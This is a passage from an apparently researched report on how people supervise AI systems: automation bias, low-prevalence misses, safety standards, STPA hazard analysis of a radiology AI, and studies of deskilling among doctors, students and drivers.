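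This reply seems right about reduced checking, which the standard can cover without new definitions. It is partly right about exposure, because the standard covers only the system's own additional errors. It fails where people lack the skill they need when the system is off, because ISO's definition of a hazard requires hazardous vehicle behaviour, and calling the specification incomplete doesn't supply any.

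Even for reduced checking, the reply works only if someone wrote down the assumption about drivers' attention. Koopman and Widen note that ISO presumes makers can complete their specifications well enough before release, when no driver has used the car for a year. Monitoring could also mislead the maker. If an onboard recorder captures fewer unexpected takeovers by drivers, the car may have improved, or drivers may have stopped noticing its errors.

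ISO could close some of these gaps in the next edition. It marked the standard "to be revised" (stage 90.92) on 14 October 2025 and began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026, which is still an early stage. The new edition's published scope has the same wording as the 2022 scope and still excludes feature abuse. The committee may have carried this text over, so it is weak evidence of what the final edition will contain.

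Two related ISO projects could also matter: a revision of the ISO 26262 vocabulary, from which ISO 21448 takes its definition of risk, and a draft SOTIF standard for earth-moving machinery.

### Normal use, use error and abnormal use

The categories used for medical devices fit the radiologist's case better. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for these devices, requires manufacturers to consider both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The 2019 edition added a definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, quoted in BSI's *Risk management for medical devices* (2019), that closely matches the ISO/IEC definition.

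A usability standard, IEC 62366-1 (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2020), divides use differently. It counts both correct use and use errors as normal use. Abnormal use is a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the maker can't reasonably do more to control through the user interface. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical-device makers, gives the example of a hospital technician who disables a respirator's alarms to avoid distraction. It explains that the standard assumes a "good user", who may still forget something, lose attention or misunderstand the device.

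A radiologist who overlooks a missing finding through inattention makes a use error within normal use, but ISO 21448 classes a similar lapse by a driver as misuse. The US Food and Drug Administration's definition of a use error, which ACRP's *Device Use Error* reproduces, also seems to fit the radiologist. Under that definition, the user does something the maker didn't expect or omits something the maker did expect, and the result surprises the user, could cause harm and isn't solely due to a device failure.

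The Johner Institute finds it puzzling that the definition of abnormal use depends on what the maker can control, but this condition seems useful for the X-ray AI. Suppose radiologists knowingly ignore an instruction to read the image before the draft. If the maker could reasonably have designed the screen to show the image first, ignoring the instruction isn't abnormal use, and the maker still has to deal with it.

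These categories don't solve the problem that some hazards take time to appear. A usability test with new users may reveal a confusing button but not a habit that takes six months to form. Under the IEC usability standard, once a maker has followed the process, the device's usability is presumed to be acceptably safe unless objective evidence shows otherwise. That evidence may come from surveillance after release.

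Lost skill is also hard to classify, because a radiologist who reads an image while the AI is unavailable isn't using the device, so the reading is neither normal nor abnormal use. An analyst could still record the loss of skill under ISO 14971 as a risk of the intended use, since it resulted from using the AI as intended. ISO (2025) has drafted guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. According to CEN, the European standards committee, the draft's annexes cover bias, examples of hazards and levels of autonomy.

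### A hazard analysis of the X-ray example

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, can identify hazards even when nothing has failed and no one has misused the system. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) introduces the method with accidents in which every component did what its makers required. In one case, rental cars brought a ferry system in Washington state to a standstill. The rental company had fitted the cars with a device that disabled them if they moved with their engines off, and the ferries' movement triggered it.

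In another example, pilots kept breaking the brake pedals in a university's flight simulator but not in the real aircraft. The simulator didn't reproduce the slight dip of the nose when an aircraft stops, so pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The best solution was to give pilots the missing feedback rather than blame them, train them or buy stronger pedals.

STPA describes a system as a set of control loops. A controller, which can be a computer or a person, acts on a process, receives feedback and forms an internal representation of the process, called the process model. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a computer that shut off a spacecraft's thruster in mid-air because its process model wrongly showed the spacecraft as on the ground.

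Car engineers already use STPA for SOTIF, and the 2021 draft of the standard included an annex on it. In a German study, *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), STPA produced 103 scenarios, 55 of which could involve SOTIF triggering conditions. The researchers excluded the others mainly because they involved failed control units or communication networks, which ISO 26262 covers.

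*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to systems that contain AI and describes it in four steps.

**Losses and hazards.** The loss to prevent in the X-ray example is harm to a patient from a wrong report. In STPA a hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions. The hospital has three to consider:

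- A radiologist has confirmed a report that is wrong.
- The AI is unavailable, and the radiologists can't read images accurately enough without it.
- Scans arrive faster than the radiologists can check them.

In the control structure, the radiologist controls the reports by correcting and confirming the AI's drafts, and managers control the radiologist's workload by setting the quota. The radiologist gets immediate feedback from the image and occasional, delayed feedback when a patient returns or a colleague rereads the image. The process model is what the radiologist believes about the AI, such as how often it misses a finding. What the radiologist learns from an image depends on their skill at searching it. Both this skill and the radiologist's beliefs about the AI can change during the year.

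**Unsafe control actions.** A control action can be unsafe because the controller omits it, takes it when it isn't needed, takes it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. The first four rows of the table below follow this order.

Loss scenarios explain why a controller might act unsafely. The analyst writes one set for a radiologist who is new to the AI and another for one who has used it for a year.

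| Unsafe control action | Why it might happen on day 1 | Why it might happen in month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist doesn't correct a draft that omits a finding | The radiologist doesn't yet know what the AI tends to miss | The radiologist expects the draft to be right and skims the image |
| The radiologist deletes a correct finding | The radiologist distrusts an unfamiliar AI | The radiologist is out of practice at judging faint findings |
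| The radiologist confirms the draft before reading the image | The new screen is confusing | Confirming first has become a habit under the higher quota |
| The radiologist stops searching the image too soon | The radiologist takes the AI's marks for a complete list | The radiologist has rarely found anything outside the marks |
| The radiologist works at the usual pace while the AI is unavailable | Unlikely to cause errors, since the radiologist worked without it until recently | The usual pace now assumes the AI's help, and unaided skill has faded |
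| Managers raise the quota | Unlikely, since they have no record to rely on | They take a year without a reported accident as proof that the AI is a reliable second check |

On day 1, a wrong report is the only realistic hazard, and training or a clearer screen would address most of its causes. By month 12, all three hazards are present even though the AI hasn't changed, and those measures would do little about the new causes. Barrett and colleagues describe the managers' reasoning as a general pattern, in which organisations relax safeguards after a period without accidents even if they were merely lucky.

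The control loop also shows how the radiologist's beliefs could go wrong without any carelessness at the start. Suppose the AI misses a finding in 20 of every 1,000 drafts. If the radiologist notices and corrects 90% of these errors, 18 are caught and 2 remain in confirmed reports. If the catch rate falls to 50%, the radiologist sees only 10 errors, and the other 10 remain. The AI now seems almost twice as reliable, although five times as many errors reach patients' doctors. The radiologist then has even more reason to skim. As with the simulator's pedals, part of the remedy may be to supply the missing feedback, for example by showing radiologists the errors that a later reading uncovered.

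STPA also has limits. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, but this is its developers' account. Barrett and colleagues accept that no method of hazard analysis guarantees a complete list. The table also doesn't show how likely each row is, and it has its last column only because the analyst chose to model a radiologist who changes over time. An analyst who modelled the radiologist only as on day 1 would have missed two of the three hazards.

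The analyst gets requirements that the hospital can test, for example that managers must not raise the quota until someone has measured the radiologists' catch rate.

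## Reduced checking and the errors that escape

If radiologists check a more accurate AI less, the hospital loses part of the gain in accuracy. Under some conditions it loses the entire gain, and more errors reach patients' doctors than before.

### When a better system lets through more errors

An escaped error is one that the supervisor doesn't catch. The catch rate is the share that the supervisor does catch, so:

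escaped errors = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose the AI makes 50 errors in every 1,000 scans and the radiologist catches 80% of them, so 10 escape. The maker then releases a version that makes only 20 errors. Because the radiologist now rarely sees a mistake, he or she checks less carefully and catches only 40% of the errors, so 12 escape. The AI makes 60% fewer errors, but the final reports contain two more errors per 1,000 scans.

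To keep the number of escaped errors at 10, the radiologist would have to catch half of the new version's errors. This break-even catch rate depends on how much the AI improves:

| Errors the new version makes per 1,000 scans | Catch rate needed to keep escaped errors at 10 |
|---|---|
| 40 | 75% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 12 | 17% |
| 10 or fewer | 0% |

If the new version makes fewer than the 10 errors that escaped before, reduced checking alone can't increase the number that escape, because even a radiologist who confirmed every draft without looking would let through fewer than 10. The risk therefore comes from moderate improvements, which lead people to check less while the AI still makes too many errors to go unchecked.

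The formula counts every error equally, so a version that makes fewer but more serious errors could still do more harm. It also leaves out errors that the radiologist introduces. The new version produces 980 correct drafts per 1,000 scans, and a radiologist who wrongly changes 1% of them adds about 10 errors, almost as many as escape checking.

### Attention and workload

People can't examine everything closely, so they tend to look where they expect to find something wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that people check less when they have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

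Checking less can be sensible in these conditions. A radiologist with a pile of urgent scans may do more good by studying a difficult image than by rereading a draft that is almost certainly right. But this depends on how often the AI is wrong, which the radiologist can only guess. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding also suggests that the hospital's higher quota, besides shortening each reading, creates the competition for attention in which people stop checking.

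Automation bias may not be specific to machines. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians read chest X-rays with advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human colleague. Under both labels, physicians who received inaccurate advice performed roughly 40% worse than those who received accurate advice.

Omissions are probably harder to catch, because the draft contains nothing wrong to correct. Shin wrote 64 radiology scenarios that each combined a lung nodule with a second, dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8% of scenarios when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. Given the same narrow instruction, the other three models reported it in 9% to 53% of scenarios. GPT-4o is now an old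 model, but any hospital that uses an AI for one narrow purpose relies on its radiologists to search the rest of the image unprompted.

### Rare errors

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known experiment, in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. When the researchers reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the targets, up from 7%.

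Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar effect among specialists doing their ordinary work. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. They added them slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%.

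Many of the missed cancers were visible to a radiologist who expected to find some. The practice had missed 15, and all six radiologists found seven of these in the later session. The settings differed in more than the number of cancers, because the radiologists knew the later session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that lower motivation can't explain the result, since the radiologists did worse in the clinic, where they believed they were treating real patients. Interruptions and time pressure in the clinic might still explain part of the result.

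*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separately estimated how well people distinguish targets from other items and how much evidence they want before they report a target. When targets became rare, people's ability to distinguish them didn't reliably change, but people demanded more evidence before reporting one. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large. The larger studies found smaller shifts, so the true average may be lower.

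These results apply only loosely to the worked example, because the experiments compared rare targets with targets that appeared about half the time, whereas the AI's update reduces the share of drafts with errors from 5% to 2%. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in how common targets were, so a drop from 5% to 2% would add only about 0.16 standard deviations. This estimate compares different experiments rather than the same people over time, but it suggests that rarity alone would not reduce a radiologist's catch rate from 80% to 40%. Workload, trust in the AI and the effort of checking would have to explain most of that fall.

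Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets. People may demand too much evidence before reporting one, or their minds may wander. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that people mentally disengage more often when targets are rare. A hospital could remind staff how often the AI is wrong if they demand too much evidence, but it may need shorter sessions or more varied work if their minds wander.

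### The effort of correcting

Accepting a draft usually takes less effort than correcting it. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates this with an experiment from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), but the full results are less clear-cut than the report's summary of them.

Beck and colleagues recruited 2,784 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each participant looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and had to decide whether the figure shown above each table, supposedly from an AI, was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves so they could control the errors.

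They varied three things at random:

- Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect.
- The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers then measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

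Bengio and colleagues report that people who had to type a correction objected less often, so they accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra effort still did harm if accepting a wrong figure is worse than rejecting a correct one, as it often is in medicine. The same could happen when a person can approve an AI agent's next action with one click but has to explain a refusal.

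Neither the bonus nor the first three figures made a meaningful difference. The second result conflicts with research cited by Bengio and colleagues, which found that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. But three figures provide much less experience than the hundreds of correct drafts a radiologist sees in a few weeks.

Participants who were more sceptical of AI accepted fewer wrong figures than those who viewed it more favourably. They also rejected more correct figures, but were more accurate overall. The researchers had measured these attitudes a week earlier for fewer than half of the participants. They couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their accuracy.

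The experiment provides little evidence about how people supervise a reliable system. More than half of the last seven figures were wrong, so a participant who rejected all of them would have scored 57%, not far below the participants' actual average. No group worked without suggestions, so the results also don't show how much the suggestions changed people's judgement.

Its most useful result for the escaped-error formula is that detection varied with the type of error. Participants caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules for what to count.

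A hospital's catch rate could therefore fall even if radiologists check as carefully as before. Suppose an AI makes 40 simple slips and 10 errors of understanding per 1,000 scans, and radiologists catch 82% of the slips and 31% of the errors of understanding. They catch 72% overall, and about 14 errors escape. If an update then removes 30 of the slips, the overall catch rate drops to 57%, because half of the remaining errors are the kind that is harder to spot, but only about 9 errors escape. To find out whether radiologists have become less careful, the hospital has to compare their catch rates on the same kinds of error.

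Paid online participants may also have less reason to check than professionals do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't had recruited experts and given them tasks that matched their work. Studies that did find it among experts doing realistic tasks generally found weaker effects. Results from online participants should therefore be discounted when estimating a radiologist's catch rate, but they don't show that professionals are immune, since the radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues were doing their own jobs.

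### How much the system decides

A system that highlights suspicious areas of an X-ray leaves the decision to the radiologist, whereas one that drafts the report makes a decision for the radiologist to confirm. Eighteen experiments on different forms of automation suggest that this difference matters. Each compared versions of a system that did different amounts of the work.

People generally performed better with the more automated version when it worked, but tended to perform worse than users of the less automated version when it broke down and they had to take over. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 after a breakdown. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown.

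Eleven experiments measured people's awareness of what was happening, in some cases by whether they followed wrong advice or overlooked a problem the system hadn't flagged. Those situations resemble the radiologist's task more than a complete breakdown does. Awareness tended to decline as automation increased, but the correlation was only −0.29. Four of the experiments found no effect, and two found that awareness improved.

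The trade-off seemed strongest when the system went from analysing information to choosing an action, with a correlation of −0.90 between automation and performance after a breakdown. But this figure seems to rest on only two studies from the same Berlin research group, one of which is *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results like these can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they regard as different in kind from simple ones.

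The hospital still has a reason to try a version that marks areas of the image and leaves the radiologist to write the conclusion. This version would save less time than a full draft. Radiologists might also get into the habit of looking only at the marks, so the hospital would still have to measure how many unmarked findings they catch.

### Partly automated driving

Supervising a car that steers itself is harder than checking a report, because the driver may have only seconds to notice an error. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on partly automated driving as mixed. Some studies, but not all, found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on. Results also differed on whether the system changed drivers' mental workload.

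Differences in experience could explain some of the disagreement. A driver trying an unfamiliar system may watch it closely, while the owners Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed said they had become complacent over time. Their accounts support the idea that attention declines gradually, but self-reports can't measure by how much.

The rarity of hazards also affects drivers. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which people looking for hazards in moving road scenes missed a larger share of them when hazards were rare, but only if they received feedback on their answers. Real driving may provide similar feedback, since each bend the car handles correctly confirms that the driver didn't need to intervene.

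Crash rates depend on both how often the car makes errors and how often the driver catches them. They could fall even as drivers paid less attention, if the car's steering had improved enough to compensate. That would still be a gain in safety, but the car would depend less on its driver than its maker assumed. Comparing crashes with the system on and off can also mislead, because drivers may use it mostly on motorways, where driving is easier.

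Many cars monitor drivers to keep them attentive. A sensor in the steering wheel can detect a pull on the wheel but, as the bottle trick shows, can't distinguish a hand from another object. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to fool, but people can look at something without noticing it. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted into a chest scan, although many had looked straight at it. If mind wandering causes many misses, a camera will fail to detect some inattentive drivers whose eyes are on the road.

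Monitoring can still prevent crashes when a driver is asleep or reading a phone. Weak measures to keep drivers attentive were one reason for the US recall that Koopman and Widen describe. But a maker can't use the number of alarms to measure the share of the car's errors that drivers catch, because drivers may learn to avoid alarms without watching for those errors.

### Remedies and their costs

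A hospital could hide the AI's draft until the radiologist has recorded a judgement of the image. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that slow, deliberate thinking can keep people from fixing on the first suggestion they see. But a radiologist who reads every image in full before seeing the draft saves little time, and the hospital may have bought the AI to save time. Bengio and colleagues warn that making people work without AI can reduce its benefits and conflict with what users want.

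Committing to an answer first could also lead people to defend it. In one study in *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants said which of two answers they leaned towards before they saw the AI's answer. The researchers then randomly gave some of them guidelines for checking the AI's answer. This comparison can show whether the guidelines help, but it can't show whether committing first helps, because all the participants did so. To test that, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to see the AI's answer immediately.

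The AI can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians, who each assessed six cases with AI input. Withholding some predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives (conditions that clinicians missed). Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, or the withheld cases may have been harder. A hospital that cares most about missed findings could be worse off with this remedy, even if its overall accuracy improved.

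Feedback can also backfire. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards reporting fewer targets was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A hospital that tells radiologists after each scan that the AI was right, as it nearly always is, could make them even less willing to disagree with it. Showing them the errors they missed seems more promising. But Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment on simulated breast screening in which summaries that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report cancer. Such summaries would also mislead staff, who might stop believing them once they found out.

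Several obvious remedies have failed in the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that increased the share of rare targets people found was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. These bursts also led people to report more targets that weren't there.

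*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested inserting extra images known to contain a target, another way of making targets less rare. This was no better at detecting targets than having two people screen the images. A hospital might still seed known errors to measure its catch rate, but it shouldn't assume that this will keep radiologists alert. A second reader costs more and would probably be less useful if both readers saw the same AI draft, because the draft could mislead both in the same way.

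Bengio and colleagues list greater accountability among the remedies researchers have proposed for older forms of automation. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence against this remedy, because a small prize for the top 10% is different from having to answer for a patient's report. But accountability can't give people knowledge they lack, and participants missed most of the errors they could catch only by understanding the counting rules. Accountability could also encourage radiologists to make unnecessary changes so that nobody can accuse them of trusting the AI too much.

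Even a few wrong changes to correct drafts can cancel the benefit of a remedy. In the worked example, the improved AI makes 20 errors and 980 correct drafts per 1,000 scans. Raising the catch rate from 40% to 60% would catch four more errors. If the remedy also led radiologists to wrongly change four more of the correct drafts, or about 0.4% of them, the number of wrong reports would stay the same.

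## Deskilling and performance when the system is taken away

By the end of the year, the radiologist in the X-ray example reads images less well when the AI is unavailable. People who perform badly without a system may have lost the skill, may never have acquired it, or may still have it and be trying less hard. The hospital needs to know which has happened, because retraining won't help a radiologist who can still recognise a faint fracture but has stopped searching for one.

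### Lost skill, missing skill and lower effort

| Explanation | Comparison that identifies it |
|---|---|
| People have lost a skill | Their unaided performance before and after a period with the system, alongside that of similar people who worked without it over the same period |
| People never acquired the skill | The unaided performance of beginners who learned with the system and beginners who learned without it, with chance deciding who gets it |
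| People are trying less hard | Their unaided performance under ordinary conditions and again when they have a strong reason to try |

A hospital that tests its radiologists only before and after a year with the AI can't tell whether a change in their scores came from the AI, harder cases or a higher quota. It needs a comparison group of radiologists who worked through the same year without the AI.

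Before-and-after tests are even less suitable for beginners, because beginners are expected to improve. Suppose a trainee finds 60% of fractures unaided in January and 70% in December after training with the AI, but would have reached 80% without it. The test would show a 10-point improvement, even though the AI reduced the trainee's learning by 10 points.

Effort is the hardest of the three to isolate, because people who don't try also get answers wrong. Timing can help, because a skill that took years to build probably won't vanish within weeks. A sudden fall in performance therefore suggests that people have changed how they work, as does a quick recovery.

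### Two studies of colonoscopy

The best-known evidence of deskilling among professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen during the inspection.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced it in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so their doctors still did many procedures without it. In these unaided procedures, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 after. This was a fall of 6 percentage points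 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 21% in relative terms.

Norwegian researchers found no such fall when they took the AI away completely. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 procedures performed by 13 doctors in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it and after its removal. The six experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across in 28.3% of procedures before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%.

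| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Unaided procedures | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| Timing of the later test | On AI-free days, while doctors used the AI on other days | After the AI's removal |
| Outcome | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Odds of detection, after against before (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Less experienced: 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
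| Main confounders | Many more procedures and different patients after the AI arrived | Different patients in the last phase, and a long study in which trainees could improve |

An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors were less likely to find a growth after using the AI. The two studies' intervals for experienced doctors overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so the results are less contradictory than they look. An odds ratio of 0.76 would mean that the Norwegian doctors' detection fell from 28.3% to about 23%, so that study can't rule out a loss of 5 points. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference between the studies, so chance could explain it.

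Factors other than the AI may also have lowered detection in Poland. The country suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 of the procedures under study in the first period and 1,382, with and without AI, in the second. Doctors may have worked faster, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, which barely changed the result, but couldn't adjust for every difference between the two groups.

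The results with AI add to this doubt. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before it was introduced. Either the patients or the pace of work had changed, or exposure to the AI had made the doctors worse at finding adenomas even while they were using it.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the Polish study's other outcomes didn't fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss. The average number of adenomas per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the interval for this difference included zero. The number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Perhaps doctors became worse only at finding small growths. The Norwegian study would have missed such an effect because it counted only polyps of 5 mm or more.

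Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. The Polish doctors had been in practice for 27.6 years on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study includes 734 procedures with AI, about 39 per doctor, although the doctors' full exposure was somewhat greater because the researchers left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the AI arrived. Skill built over decades seems unlikely to fade that quickly. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without the AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

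Lower effort could also explain why the two studies differ. The Polish doctors knew the AI would be back within days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using the AI.

The Norwegian result is less reassuring for trainees. Their last-phase procedures came an average of 17 months after their first-phase ones, and they might have been expected to improve in that time. The lack of change could therefore mean that the AI held back their learning. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time on detection, which counts against this explanation, but they had no group of trainees who learned without the AI. Three of the seven trainees also performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

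Doctors may also have shifted their attention to other parts of the job. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this skill reallocation in a letter that shares the Polish study's title. An endoscopist who relies on the AI to spot growths might spend more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this shift is unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish study can't test this idea because it measured detection, not how well doctors did those other tasks.

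In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors say their study was designed to generate hypotheses. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) likewise grades the evidence as a signal from a single study. Together, the two colonoscopy studies make it plausible that doctors' unaided detection drops temporarily while they use AI for part of their work. They don't establish a lasting loss or justify a hospital using the 6-point drop as its forecast.

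### Experiments on effort and learning

Randomized experiments avoid the problem of changing patients, though most are short and use simple tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), online participants worked through a series of problems, and a randomly chosen group could consult an assistant based on GPT-5. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone answered three more questions unaided.

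| Task | Group | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | Had used AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | No AI | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Fractions, second experiment | Had used AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | No AI | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Reading comprehension | Had used AI | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| | No AI | 89% | 1% | 10% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants who had the AI could pass this filter by copying its answers. When the researchers used an unaided pretest instead, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

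Participants could skip a question without penalty, so skipping is a fairly direct sign of giving up. In the reading task, the AI group skipped 7 percentage points more questions than the control group. Even if the AI group would have solved all of those extra questions, skipping would explain only 7 points of the 13-point gap between the groups. The rest came from wrong answers, which could reflect either less ability or less care.

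Probably none of this is deskilling in the strict sense, because adults don't lose the ability to read in fifteen minutes. Practice explains part of the gap in the fraction tasks, since the control group had worked through more problems themselves. It seems a weaker explanation for reading, because five practice questions can't have taught the control group much. Lower effort is more likely there. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so participants had less reason to try than a radiologist has. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might have worn off within an hour.

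How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second fraction experiment, 61% of those with the AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final questions. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. But because participants chose how to use the AI, those who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task, even though the groups' pretest scores were similar.

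Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, used similar fraction problems, but their assistant offered guidance by default and gave the complete answer only when someone explicitly asked. They also told participants to expect a test without the assistant. People who had practised with it solved 62% of the test questions, against 65% for those who had practised without AI.

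That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the odds ratio of 0.80 had an interval from 0.42 to 1.51, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial loss or gain. Fewer than 40% of participants with the basic assistant ever asked for a complete answer. This may be why the loss was smaller than in Liu and colleagues' experiments, though the warning about the test could also have kept people practising.

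A study of logic puzzles shows more clearly how people can fail to acquire a skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 participants use clues to put six objects in the right order. Participants worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, then alone again. Each request for help revealed one object's correct position and deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point.

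All three groups became faster at placing objects correctly. People without help improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. The evidence for a difference between cheap help and none was weak, because the difference was significant only in a one-sided test at the 10% level. In the final phase the groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without help.

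How often people asked for help didn't predict how much they improved. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking did improve more, although Wu and colleagues didn't assign this behaviour at random. When the researchers used middle-phase scores to predict final scores, which people earned without help, the predictions were too high for people who had used help in the middle phase and too low for those who hadn't. A hospital could likewise overestimate radiologists' skill if it judged them by the reports they produce with the AI.

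### Students, programmers and pilots

Longer studies of students also suggest that the form of help matters. Maier and colleagues describe a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with unrestricted AI. They did better during practice but worse in the exam than students without AI, and didn't notice the decline. A version of the AI that guided students without giving full answers prevented the loss. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Barcaui that found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI.

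The March edition of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found clear gains while students had the AI and mixed effects once they worked alone. The November edition, from Stanford's AI Hub for Education (2026), covers 52 papers relevant to schools that can test cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Only five of the new studies of students took place in American schools. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* that some uses of AI look more promising than others, but that almost all come with caveats.

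Some recent meta-analyses are more favourable to AI in education, but they may not be reliable. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports on a review that found serious flaws in meta-analyses of this kind.

Many programmers now check code that AI has written, and they need to be able to read and debug code to catch the AI's mistakes. According to Wu and colleagues, an experiment by Shen and Tamkin found that AI assistance can weaken these skills, along with programmers' understanding of concepts. Some programmers preserved their learning by using the AI in ways that kept them thinking. Liu and colleagues count this experiment among the studies with small samples, so its estimates of the size of these effects deserve caution.

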